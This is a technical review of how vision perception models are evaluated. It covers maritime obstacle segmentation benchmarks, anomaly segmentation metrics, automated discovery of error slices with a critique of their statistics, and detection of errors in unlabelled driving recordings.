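The MODS test set contains 80,828 stereo image pairs recorded from a boat off the Slovenian coast. The boat's main cameras were about 0.7 m above the water, and an expert steered it straight towards some obstacles and close past others. Annotators labelled one frame in ten, drawing boxes around boats, people and other floating objects and tracing the line where piers and shores meet the water. According to *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (2022), this produced 63,579 labelled objects and 10,706 waterline annotations. They didn't label every pixel because an error at the base of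 a pier can cause a collision, while an error at the top doesn't affect the boat.

MODS measures waterline error as the root mean square vertical distance, in pixels, between the detected and true lines. Suppose the detected line is 2 pixels off in nine columns and 20 pixels off in the tenth, where the segmenter has missed the corner of a pier. The average error is 3.8 pixels, but the root mean square is √((9 × 2² + 20²)/10) = 6.6 pixels, because squaring gives more weight to the dangerous error at the pier.

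As with obstacles on a road, the same pixel error causes a larger distance error when the object is farther away. If the camera is 0.7 m above flat water and has an assumed focal length of 700 pixels, detecting a pier's waterline 5 pixels too high increases the pier's estimated distance from 10 m to 11.1 m, or from 50 m to 102 m for a farther pier.

### What pixel scores hide on the water

The MODS pictures all come from one stretch of coast. *LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023) presents a more varied set of 4,006 labelled pictures from lakes, rivers and seas. The researchers took them from their own recordings, online videos and older datasets, including nearly all of MaSTr1325. To make the set harder, they ran a segmenter on the online videos and added frames in which it missed obstacles or mistook reflections for obstacles. Models therefore probably score lower on this set than they would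 on a random sample of pictures from the same waters.

LaRS counts an obstacle as found if the segmenter labels more than 70% of its pixels as obstacle. Each separate patch of "obstacle" on open water is a false alarm. The F1 score combines precision and recall, with TP for obstacles found, FP for false alarms and FN for misses:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The waterline score is the share of correctly labelled pixels in a narrow band around the true waterline. Like Boundary IoU, it excludes the interiors of large regions, which are easy to label.

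| Segmenter | Mean IoU | Waterline score | Obstacle precision | Obstacle recall | Obstacle F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 90.1 | 75.7 | 8.6 | 70.6 | 15.4 |
| WaSR | 96.6 | 71.0 | 59.9 | 63.4 | 61.6 |
| SegFormer | 96.8 | 78.6 | 63.8 | 77.5 | 70.0 |
| KNet | 97.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |

UNet raised more than ten false alarms for every obstacle it found, despite a mean IoU of 90.1. WaSR and KNet differ by only 0.6 points in mean IoU but by almost 12 points in F1. Even KNet missed about one obstacle in five. Most of the difference between the methods came from small obstacles, which hardly affect mean IoU. *Tiny Obstacle Discovery by Occlusion-Aware Multilayer Regression* (2021) gives the example of a 7 by 8 pixel obstacle, which covers less than 0.005% of a 1,278 by 958 pixel image.

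Žust and colleagues also labelled each picture with its conditions. F1 dropped sharply at night and with strong reflections, but only slightly with moderate reflections. Among the other conditions, the segmenters did best with sun glitter, fog and wakes, and worst with rain, a dirty lens and floating plants or debris. Bovcon and colleagues report that glitter was a serious problem for methods that relied on hand-designed features, so learned features seem to have reduced that problem considerably.

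Training data had a large effect on false alarms. The team trained KNet on four sets of pictures and tested each version on LaRS:

| Training pictures | Precision | Recall | False alarms per obstacle found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaSTr1325 | 28.2 | 69.9 | 2.5 |
| MaSTr1478 | 52.1 | 67.0 | 0.9 |
| MaSTr1478 and ROSEBUD, a river dataset | 55.0 | 67.5 | 0.8 |
| LaRS | 67.6 | 80.4 | 0.5 |

MaSTr1478 adds 153 images of inland waters with strong reflections to MaSTr1325. Training with them cut the number of false alarms per obstacle found by almost two-thirds, though recall fell slightly. Some of the improvement may come from the new locations rather than the reflections, but the result suggests that many of the false alarms came from a gap in the training images rather than a limit on what a camera can record.

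Video can also help, because the texture of water changes from frame to frame. In a previous study with a smaller training set, a version of WaSR that also uses earlier frames clearly outperformed single-frame WaSR. On LaRS, its F1 was only 0.5 points higher, though it helped in night scenes. Žust and colleagues think the larger and more varied training set had already provided most of the benefit.

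### Maritime results in 2025 and 2026

Teams now compete on LaRS every year. In 2025, a segmenter called WaterFormer won the main obstacle contest. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025) reports that the top three entries beat the previous winner, with clear gains on very small objects, thin structures and dark scenes, but it still lists tiny objects and ambiguous appearances as open problems.

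The 2026 contest measured panoptic quality, which also requires the model to separate individual objects and name their classes. The winner, a transformer segmenter built on DINOv3, scored 53.5 (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026, *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*). PanSR, a specialised maritime model that the organisers ran outside the competition, scored 57.3.

| Model | Water, sky and fixed obstacles | Boats, buoys, swimmers and other separate objects |
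|---|---|---|
| PanSR | 95.4 | 43.0 |
| 2026 winner | 95.8 | 37.7 |
| Organisers' baseline | 92.5 | 22.3 |

By this measure, segmentation is nearly solved for large surfaces but not for separate objects. The winner did better than PanSR at night, in overexposed pictures and with heavy reflections. Kiefer and colleagues attribute this to DINOv3's training on a very large image collection. PanSR's biggest advantage was on the smallest obstacles, which are the most numerous and had the lowest detection rates for every model.

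A small boat may not be able to run such large models. A separate contest required each segmenter to process at least 30 pictures a second on a small, low-power computer. The best 2026 entry had a mean IoU of 93.8, a waterline score of 68.3 and an obstacle F1 of 66.0. The 2025 winner did slightly better on all three, with 95.7, 72.5 and 67.1.

Other sensors help at night but don't remove the problem. In a contest that used colour cameras, thermal cameras and lidar, the organisers' model had an IoU of 70.1 for moving obstacles by day and 37.0 at night. The second-placed entry's IoU fell from 70.3 to 7.4. In a contest that used only thermal images, one team found the skyline and deleted any buoy or other navigation marker its detector had reported above it, which raised AP by 1.2 points.

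### Unknown obstacles on the road

Boats can encounter driftwood or debris that no training set includes. A detector trained on boats and swimmers has no class for these objects, but a segmenter that separates water from everything else can still mark them as obstacles. Street-scene segmenters have many more classes but usually no general class for obstacles, so they must label a mattress on a motorway as road, car or another of their existing classes.

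Anomaly segmentation gives each pixel a score for how poorly it fits the known classes. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class. If a segmenter gives a pixel probabilities of 0.55 for road, 0.30 for pavement and 0.15 for car, the anomaly score is 0.45. Segmenters often assign unfamiliar objects to a known class with high probability, so this score misses them. The score can also be high for ordinary parts of a scene, such as the edge between a road and a pavement.

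Two benchmarks measure how well such scores work. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) built one part of *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* by pasting objects such as animals into Cityscapes pictures. Another part uses real photographs of small objects on roads, so a network can't react to pasted outlines. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs. Its anomaly set has 100 test pictures in which an unfamiliar object, such as an animal or a strange vehicle, can appear anywhere. Its obstacle set has 327 pictures of things lying on the road ahead.

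Both benchmarks report the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). The scoring program lowers the threshold on the anomaly score until 95% of the pixels on unknown objects are above it. FPR95 is the share of all other pixels that are above the same threshold, so lower is better. Even an FPR95 of 1% can be a nuisance in practice, because in an image with a million ordinary pixels, 10,000 would be wrongly flagged, enough for a hundred false obstacles of 100 pixels each.

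FPR95 can also hide missed objects. Suppose a road picture of a million pixels shows a cow that covers 19,200 pixels and eight bricks that cover 100 pixels each. These unknown objects cover 20,000 pixels in total, so 95% recall requires a method to mark 19,000 of those pixels. A method that marks 19,000 of the cow's pixels and none of the bricks meets this requirement. If it also marks 4,900 of the 980,000 ordinary pixels, its FPR95 is 0.5%, which is an excellent score even though the method missed eight of the nine objects.

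*SegmentMeIfYouCan* therefore also counts objects. The scoring program treats each connected patch of unknown pixels as one object and compares it with all predicted patches that touch it. It uses an adjusted IoU that leaves out pixels belonging to other unknown objects, so a prediction covering two neighbouring obstacles doesn't unfairly lower the score of either. An object counts as found if its adjusted IoU exceeds a threshold. A predicted patch counts as a false alarm if too small a share of it lies on unknown objects. The program calculates F1 with the same formula as before, at thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75, and averages the results.

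In the example, the cow's IoU is 19,000/19,200 = 0.99, so it counts as found at every threshold. If the 4,900 false pixels form three separate patches, F1 is 2/(2 + 3 + 8) = 0.15. A second method that marks all eight bricks and 80% of the cow, with the same three false patches, has an F1 of 18/(18 + 3) = 0.86. But it finds only 81% of the unknown pixels, so it must lower its threshold to reach 95%, which may make its FPR95 much worse than the first method's.

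Real methods show the same gap. One of the strongest early entries on the obstacle set trains a segmenter to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for unfamiliar objects. Its FPR95 was 0.8%, but its average F1 was only about 49%.

The maritime results suggest that grouping all obstacles into one class could reduce the harm from unfamiliar objects. On LaRS, the transformer segmenter Mask2Former often detected an obstacle without classifying it, and about 24% of the panoptic models' predictions on separate obstacles were "void". Mask2Former's panoptic quality for those obstacles was only 21.8. When Žust and colleagues counted every obstacle class and "void" as "obstacle", the same model had an F1 of 71.1, close to KNet's 73.4. The two scores measure different things, but the combined "obstacle" class is enough for a boat that only needs to avoid a floating object, not identify it.

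## Searching for weak groups that nobody has named

Researchers built test sets for fog, glass or moved cameras because they suspected that those conditions cause errors. A detector may also fail on groups that nobody has thought of, such as cars at airports or people on horseback. Slice discovery is the automatic search for such groups. A program examines a model's output on labelled images and looks for a describable subset where the errors are concentrated.

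Let D be the full set of test cases and S a subset of it, and let e be 1 for a case that the model gets wrong and 0 for one that it gets right. S is an error slice if its mean error exceeds the overall mean error by more than a threshold τ:

(1/|S|) Σ_S e − (1/|D|) Σ_D e > τ

If a detector misses 10% of all pedestrians but 35% of those pushing a bicycle, the difference is 0.25. This exceeds the commonly used threshold of τ = 0.2, so pedestrians pushing bicycles are an error slice.

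The condition alone is too easy to meet. The set of all the model's errors meets it, with a mean error of 1, but is useless to an engineer. The cases must also share a describable property, which the formula can't measure. Slice discovery methods differ mainly in how they handle this second requirement.

### Clusters of similar pictures

The older methods group pictures first and describe the groups afterwards. They represent each picture by an embedding, a list of numbers taken from inside a network, which is similar for pictures that the network treats as similar. They then look for regions of this space where errors are common. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, compare the designs of several such methods, including these three:

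| Method | Network that supplies the embedding | Numbers kept per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | The model under test | All |
| Domino | CLIP, a separate network trained on pictures and their captions | 128 |
| PlaneSpot | The model under test | 2 |

All three describe a group by a bell-shaped region of the space. PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues designed themselves, works on one class at a time. It compresses each picture's embedding to two numbers and adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third. It then fits a mixture of bell curves to these points, treats each curve as a group, and ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors. A group with 10 errors in 20 pictures scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, and a group with 30 errors in 150 scores 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the larger group comes first despite its lower error rate.

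Someone still has to work out what the pictures in a group have in common. Domino can choose a description automatically from a list of phrases, but automatic descriptions don't always make sense. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites "a photo of skiing at sandal" as an example.

### Tags and their combinations

HiBug2 describes the pictures before grouping them. A vision-language model from the GPT family proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole picture, such as visibility, clutter and sharpness. It compares pairs of pictures and lists their differences to find attributes that vary within the dataset. The program then makes a fixed list of tags for each attribute, such as "fully visible" and "partly hidden", and the model gives every case one tag per attribute. Any tag or combination of tags defines a slice.

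The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 attributes of four tags each, there are 1,140 ways to choose three attributes and 64 ways to choose one tag from each, for a total of 72,960 three-tag slices. HiBug2 can skip most of the small ones because adding a tag never makes a slice larger. If only eight pedestrians in the dataset are lying down, no combination that includes "lying down" can reach the minimum of ten cases, so the program ignores them all. In one test with four-tag slices, this search was about 510 times faster than checking every combination. The same shortcut doesn't work for error rates, because a group with a normal error rate can contain a smaller group with a high one.

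Chen and colleagues applied the method to cars and pedestrians in KITTI. They counted a three-tag combination as an error slice if its mean IoU was at least 0.2 below the detector's average. They found 4,808 error slices for YOLOv8 and 2,014 for CO-DINO, a transformer detector. Two other detectors had counts in between.

These thousands of weak slices share many of the same pedestrians. With 20 attributes, every pedestrian belongs to 1,140 three-tag slices, so a few difficult cases can lower the scores of hundreds of slices at once. The worst tenth of slices overlapped by an average of 86% across the four detectors, compared with 31% across three image classifiers in another test. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detectors fail on cases that are hard for any detector. Errors in KITTI's labels could also contribute to the overlap, since they would count against all four detectors.

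Like error counts, such a search can't cover conditions missing from the collection. *FailureAtlas* (2025) adds that a fixed collection makes it hard to isolate the cause of a failure, and that generated test images can reduce this problem. HiBug2 tries to predict error slices outside its collection by replacing one tag in a known error slice with the most similar tag for the same attribute. YOLOv8's performance on the predicted slices was 64.6% below its average, so weaknesses seem to extend to similar conditions.

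### One object instead of one picture

A detector may find ten of the twelve cars in a street, miss the other two and mistake a skip for a lorry. An embedding of the whole image is the same for all of these results, so it can't separate the missed cars from the ones the detector found. The search therefore has to treat each object as a separate case. It also has to use both ground-truth and predicted boxes, because a miss has only a ground-truth box and a false alarm has only a predicted one.

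An object's surroundings can still help explain an error. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) show a car detector's false alarm, where the box contains three barrels. A larger crop reveals that the barrels are in the sidecar of a motorcycle, which probably explains the error. Their program therefore computes one embedding for the box and another for a region twice its size, and joins the two. It then clusters the misses and false alarms, leaving out isolated ones. For each error, a vision-language model answers questions about the region, and a language model uses the answers to suggest a cause. The program summarises these suggestions for each cluster.

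An error rate cannot be calculated from errors alone, so VISLIX adds correct detections to each cluster of errors. It adds those that are closer to one of the errors than the errors typically are to one another. The precision and recall of each slice depend on this rule.

Six engineers who work on driving systems tried the program on detectors trained on Pascal VOC photographs. The program found 13 slices for the car detector, including one of errors at airports and another in which the detector classified motorcycles as cars. The engineers also noticed that some apparent failures were labelling errors. When three of them examined the person detector, one spotted a dense group of errors involving people and horses that the clustering had missed.

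One engineer suspected that snow caused problems and searched for cars in snowy weather. He adjusted the search until it returned 5 false alarms and 8 misses, and the program reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. It must have counted only three correct detections, since 3/8 ≈ 0.38 and 3/11 ≈ 0.27. But the search covered only the descriptions of errors, and the program added correct detections by their similarity to those errors, so it might have left out clearly visible cars that the detector found in the snow. Snow may well be a weakness of this detector, but measuring it would require a set of all the cars in snow, including those the detector found.

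The written explanations have faults too. According to the summary for one of the dog detector's slices, the detector may have mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think they more likely hid part of the dog. Some of the engineers also found the explanations superficial.

### Hypotheses written by a language model

GH-ESD, a method from Apple, starts with whole phrases instead of clusters or tags. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SliceLens*, presented it under that earlier name in December 2025 and later revised it. It works in four steps:

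1. A language model receives a short description of the task, such as detecting bicycles, and uses general knowledge to suggest causes of failure, such as a bicycle lying on the ground.
2. A vision-language model describes marked regions in a sample of the pictures, and the language model turns these descriptions into further hypotheses, such as "bicycle obscured by a person".
3. For each hypothesis, the vision-language model judges whether each marked region matches the phrase, answering yes or no.
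4. A statistical test checks whether errors become more common as the match becomes more certain.

In step 3, the program uses the scores z that the vision-language model gives to the words "yes" and "no" before it answers. It converts them into a confidence between 0 and 1:

P(yes) = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

If the scores are 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the confidence is 0.82. The confidence keeps more information than a tag, because a bicycle barely covered by someone's arm can get a lower value than one mostly hidden.

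A phrase can also express relations that are awkward to capture with tags, such as which object hides which. But the method can only test hypotheses that the language model proposes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how complete the list of hypotheses is.

### Planted blind spots

To test a search method, researchers need to know which blind spots it should find, but nobody has a complete list for an ordinary model. Plumb and colleagues therefore created *SpotCheck*, which trains models to have blind spots that the researchers choose.

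Each picture shows simple shapes, and the model has to decide whether any of them is a square. The shapes vary in properties such as size, colour and texture. To plant a blind spot, the team mislabels every training picture of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle, and the model learns the wrong answer for them. In the tests, models were about 99% accurate outside their blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

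A group returned by a search method belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of its pictures do. The method has discovered the blind spot if such groups together contain at least 80% of its pictures. Suppose a blind spot has 100 pictures and the method returns two separate groups of 50, with 45 and 40 pictures from the blind spot. Both groups belong to the blind spot and together contain 85% of its pictures, so the method has discovered it.

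Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on 100 models with one to three blind spots each. They then repeated the test with COCO photographs, planting blind spots such as "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Blind spots discovered, synthetic pictures | Returned groups that belong to no blind spot, synthetic pictures | Blind spots discovered, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
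| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even the best method found fewer than half of the planted blind spots in photographs, despite the more lenient thresholds. Discovery rates fell when a model had more than one blind spot, partly because the methods merged several into one group. Most of the methods were also worse at finding narrowly defined blind spots. The COCO test has no figure for false discoveries, because models trained on photographs also have blind spots that nobody planted, and what looks like a false discovery may be one of those.

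Mislabelling produces almost total failure, which should be easier to find than a natural blind spot with an error rate of 30 or 40%. All the models were also classifiers. Still, SpotCheck lets different teams compare methods on the same known faults, and *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) used it to compare its own method with PlaneSpot.

### A benchmark made from real errors

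Zhang and colleagues built GESD to test the search on real errors by detectors and segmenters. They combined more than 12,000 images from COCO, KITTI and a face-detection dataset, and ran several detectors and Mask R-CNN on them. After studying the errors, experts defined 21 slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, such as closed umbrellas that were missed and sheets of paper that were labeled as books. Annotators spent 1,500 hours checking which cases belonged to each slice and correcting the boxes and outlines.

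The main score is precision at 10. For each defined slice, the scoring program takes the search method's best-matching slice and calculates what fraction of its ten most confident cases belong to the defined one. GH-ESD averaged 0.73 on the detection slices, against 0.63 for the best competing method. In the first version of the paper, the best competitor scored only 0.31, so the size of GH-ESD's lead depends heavily on the choice of competitors. On the segmentation slices, GH-ESD averaged about 0.81.

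GH-ESD worked better when applied to individual objects than to whole pictures. For faces partly hidden by objects, its precision at 10 was 0.80 on individual faces and 0.60 on whole pictures.

A high score doesn't guarantee a correct description. These are some of the matches for detection and segmentation:

| Slice defined by the experts | Best match from GH-ESD | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|
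| Closed umbrella missed | Closed umbrella | 0.6 |
| Person in a car missed | Out-of-focus person | 0.9 |
| Aeroplane outline too large where something hides part of it | Aeroplanes with custom paint jobs | 0.9 |
| Surfboard on land missed | None | 0.0 |

In the second row, nine of the ten cases were people in cars, but the description mentions only blur. An engineer who relied on that description might collect thousands of blurred photographs of pedestrians without fixing the problem with people in cars.

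The last step in building GESD limits what it can test. Wherever a model had made an error outside the defined slices, the team replaced its output with the ground truth. If a detector had made 1,000 errors and 300 belonged to defined slices, the other 700 would be removed, and the detector would appear perfect outside those slices. GESD therefore can't test whether a search method would mistake a chance cluster of unrelated errors for a blind spot. In real use, such errors may be the majority. GESD also can't show whether a method would find a weak group that the experts had overlooked, because the errors in that group were removed too.

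### Weak groups that arise by chance

Suppose a detector misses 10% of objects at random and has no blind spots. The chance that it misses four or more objects in a group of ten is:

1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057) = 0.013

The four numbers in brackets are the probabilities of zero, one, two and three misses. A search of 1,000 such groups will therefore find, on average, about 13 that have an error rate of at least 40% by chance alone. Each would pass as an error slice at τ = 0.2. Overlap between the groups doesn't change this average, but it makes the false results more likely to occur together.

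Searches based on tags can check far more than 1,000 groups. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the original HiBug to GESD, their tags allowed 36,486 three-tag combinations. If each combination contained ten cases and had a true error rate of 10%, about 470 would exceed a 30% error rate by chance and look like error slices. The chance of a group doing so falls from 1.3% with ten cases to 0.24% with 20 and about 0.002% with 50.

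One remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false result by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false slice among 1,000 below 5%, each slice must have a result that chance would produce less than 0.005% of the time. A group of ten cases would need at least seven errors. A real blind spot with a 40% error rate produces that many only about 5% of the time, so the correction would miss most blind spots of this size. A group of 50 cases would need 16 errors, and a blind spot with the same error rate would reach that number about 90% of the time.

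The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false results among the accepted slices. It sorts the slices by p-value, from lowest to highest. With a limit of 10% and 1,000 slices, it accepts the first 20 if the twentieth has a p-value of at most 20/1,000 × 0.10 = 0.002. On average, no more than about two of those 20 should be false.

The better remedy is to use the first set of images only to find candidates, then test them on fresh images. Suppose researchers collect 50 new cases for each of 30 candidates. After correcting for 30 tests, they need at least 13 errors in a group's 50 cases to confirm it as a blind spot. A harmless group reaches this number about once in 1,000 attempts, while a blind spot with a 40% error rate reaches it about 99% of the time. Researchers should choose the new cases by the group's description, without looking at the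 model's output. This also tests the description. If a group is described as blurred pedestrians but the model's weakness is with people in cars, new images of blurred pedestrians won't confirm it.

GH-ESD's slope test does not meet this standard. The test fits a straight line relating error rate to confidence for the cases above a confidence cutoff, repeats this for other cutoffs, and keeps the steepest upward slope. If this slope exceeds a threshold, the hypothesis counts as an error slice. On GESD, the test gave an F1 score 3.7% higher on average than a simple threshold on the error rate, and the result depended less on the exact threshold.

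But choosing the steepest of several slopes favours chance patterns, and a fit can use as few as five cases. If two of five evenly spaced cases are errors, the line slopes upwards in four of the ten possible arrangements. A rising line also doesn't guarantee that the formal condition is met, since the error rate among the most confident matches could rise from 2% to 8% and still be below an overall rate of 10%. GESD is a weak test of whether the method rejects chance patterns because it contains no errors outside its defined slices.

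The revised paper also describes a variant that uses a rank correlation and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This variant accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, but its results still need to be confirmed on fresh images. The original slope test is better suited to choosing candidates than to confirming them.

### What people conclude from a slice

Even a real slice is of little use if people misread it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from the output of Domino and PlaneSpot. The model was a ResNet-18 that listed the objects in COCO photographs, and the errors were objects it failed to list.

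Fifteen computer science students each examined 12 groups of 20 pictures. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the model's errors. The students didn't know which were which. For each group, they described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. Johnson and colleagues then searched for pictures that matched each description, checked them by hand and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if that accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy for the object's class. They found at least 15 matching pictures for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

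| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions | Pictures that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant, even though PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blind spots in COCO. A method that finds planted blind spots therefore doesn't necessarily lead people to correct conclusions. More than a third of the descriptions based on random errors were correct, so looking through a model's errors is a reasonable first step.

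The students' descriptions fitted more of the pictures in groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, but descriptions that fitted more pictures were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two methods' groups. Yet researchers often present similar-looking pictures as evidence that a method works. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for example, shows sampled pictures of pedestrians from its own slices and Spotlight's, and reports that its own are consistently coherent.

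Plumb and colleagues give an example of how a coherent group can mislead. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a search method returns only the other 10%, the model misclassifies every picture in the group, and they all show a zebra with a person. A user would conclude that the model always fails on such pictures.

People also interpreted the same pictures differently. Three students saw each group, and for the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three descriptions were equivalent only 25% of the time and all different 30% of the time. In one case, all three students concluded that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza.

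The study was small, and its participants were students instead of engineers working on their own systems. The pictures used to check the descriptions came from the same collection that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched, so they may have included some of the errors the students had already seen. That would make some descriptions look more accurate than they were.

### Retraining on a found slice

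If a slice reflects a real weakness, training on more pictures like those in it should help. To show that these pictures made the difference, researchers need to compare the result with that of the same amount of additional training on other pictures.

Chen and colleagues made this comparison with the detector RTMDet-X. They chose about 500 extra training pictures that matched its worst slices and tested the result on pictures they hadn't used to find the slices. The scores are averages over five runs:

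| Extra training pictures | AP |
|---|---|
| None | 65.1 |
| Chosen at random | 65.5 |
| Chosen with HiBug | 67.3 |
| Chosen with HiBug2 | 68.3 |

Choosing pictures by slice raised AP by 2.8 points more than choosing them at random. This is good evidence that the slices contained useful information, although overall AP doesn't show which weaknesses improved.

Yan and colleagues report a similar gain with VISLIX, but their evidence is weaker. The engineers had saved eight slices for the person detector, including people in boats, people inside vehicles and infants. Yan and colleagues selected similar pictures from the training set and trained the detector on them for one more pass. AP rose from 75.4 to 78.8 when they selected pictures by embedding, and to 78.5 when they used the written descriptions. Another pass over the ordinary training set lowered it to 72.7. But they seem to have measured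 AP on the same validation pictures the slices came from, and they don't report repeated runs in the main results. The 2.7-point drop after ordinary training suggests that a single extra pass can change the score by nearly as much as the reported gain.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve a Faster R-CNN detector on bicycles partly hidden by people. They used GH-ESD to find training pictures that probably showed this pattern. They then used GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups on which the model has a high loss. With q for a group's weight, L for its loss and η for a small constant, each training step updates the weight as follows and then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1:

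q ← q × exp(ηL)

AP for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 with GroupDRO, but only to 28.6 with ordinary further training on bicycle pictures. However, the ordinary training started with a learning rate of 0.00001 and GroupDRO with 0.00005, so the GroupDRO detector could change more at each step. The group weights hardly moved, because η was also set to 0.00001. Ten passes over the 3,252 pictures in batches of 16 take about 2,030 steps, and over that many steps a constant loss of 1 would raise a group's weight by only 2% before rescaling. The gain therefore probably came from giving every group equal weight at the start, the higher learning rate, or both. A fairer comparison would use the same learning rate for both detectors and report AP separately for hidden and unhidden bicycles.

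Plumb and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods that fixed a single blind spot often lowered performance on others, so each weak group needs its own score. After retraining, engineers should use new pictures to test the repaired group and every other weak group they know of.

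## Finding errors in recordings without labels

Slice discovery needs labelled images, but a fleet of test cars records far more video than people can label. Without ground truth, a program can still compare a detector's outputs with one another, because if two outputs contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a detector may find a car, lose it for a third of a second and find it again, even though the car existed throughout. It may also find an object in the video from one camera but not in the video from another mounted beside it, even though both cameras record nearly the same street.

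Suppose a car films the road at ten frames a second. Its detector detects a vehicle ahead in frames 1 to 8, nothing in frames 9 to 11, and the same vehicle again in frame 12. The detector may have missed the vehicle because of a change as small as a one-pixel shift. Or a passing lorry may have hidden the vehicle for those three frames, in which case the detector made no mistake. A useful method has to find such gaps and then separate real misses from gaps where the vehicle wasn't visible.

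### Gaps between frames and between cameras

*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal et al., 2017) describes a system that finds errors in unlabeled recordings in two steps. The first step collects possible missed detections from two kinds of disagreement.

One kind of check compares successive frames. A tracking program follows each detected object and predicts where it will be in the next frame. In the example, the program predicts the position of the vehicle's box in frame 9 but finds no matching detection there, so the box becomes a candidate error. Because the prediction uses only earlier frames, the system can flag the vehicle in frame 9 without waiting for it to reappear in frame 12.

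The other kind is between the left and right cameras. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two pictures, and the difference is called the disparity. For a focal length of f pixels, cameras B metres apart and an object Z metres away:

d = fB/Z

With a focal length of 720 pixels and cameras 0.5 m apart, a vehicle 20 m away appears 18 pixels further to the left in the right-hand picture than in the left-hand one. The system estimates this shift, called disparity, by matching the two pictures. It then moves each detected box by the disparity and looks for a detection there in the other picture. If there is none, the moved box becomes a candidate error.

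Many candidates are noise. A tracker can drift onto the background, and a false alarm that lasts eight frames and then stops looks just like a miss. The second step therefore uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to judge each candidate. It uses 12 measurements for candidates from the tracker and 11 for those from the stereo cameras. For the tracker's candidates, the most useful measurements were how much other tracks overlapped the candidate and how confident those tracks were, while the length of the candidate's own track mattered less.

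Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the classifier on 12 sequences from a video game, whose engine supplies the ground truth, and tested it on KITTI's real driving videos with three detectors. They measured average precision (AP), which combines precision, the share of flagged candidates that are real misses, with recall, the share of real misses that the classifier flags. The classifier's AP ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, compared with 0.54 to 0.87 for treating every candidate as an error.

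Recall here seems to cover only misses that had already become candidates, so an object that neither kind of disagreement revealed wouldn't lower the score. A stricter test is to add the recovered objects to the detector's output and score the result. Adding them raised F1 by 4.2 points for SSD, 3.6 for RRC and 0.9 for Faster R-CNN, but the highest F1 among the three was still only 87.5%.

The two kinds of disagreement exposed largely different errors. For RRC on KITTI, the system flagged 1,335 errors by comparing successive frames and 1,509 by comparing the stereo cameras' images, but only 493 errors were in both sets.

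The team also ran the system on unlabelled recordings from Oxford and plotted the flagged errors on a map. Several junctions had about twice as many errors per frame as others that looked similar. Such a map can point to unsuspected blind spots, but busier junctions also have more objects to miss, and the tracker is less reliable in crowded scenes.

### Model assertions

Engineers can also write down directly what an output should never look like. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, call such a rule a model assertion. It is a short function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means that it found nothing wrong. They wrote four for vehicle detectors and checked 50 random alarms from each by hand:

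| Assertion | When it raises an alarm | Alarms with a real model error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object appears, disappears and reappears within a set time | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | A box from the lidar detector matches no box from the camera detector | 98% |

With a time limit of one second, the flicker assertion catches the vehicle in the example, but only when the detector finds it again in frame 12. If the detector never found it again, the assertion would not flag it, whereas the tracker in *Failing to Learn* would still have produced a candidate in frame 9. The assertion can also miss short gaps when the frame rate is low. The driving dataset nuScenes has labelled pictures only twice a second, so a gap of three-tenths of a second can fall between two of them, and Kang and colleagues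 didn't use the flicker assertion on that dataset.

The precision was high partly because the detectors were weak. The camera detector scored only 10.6 AP on nuScenes, so almost any disagreement with lidar was likely to involve a real error. The hand check measured precision but not recall, so it doesn't show how many errors the assertions missed.

Assertions can find errors that a detector makes with high confidence, which engineers would miss if they reviewed only its uncertain outputs. In a night-time street video, some of the errors were in the top 6% of boxes by confidence.

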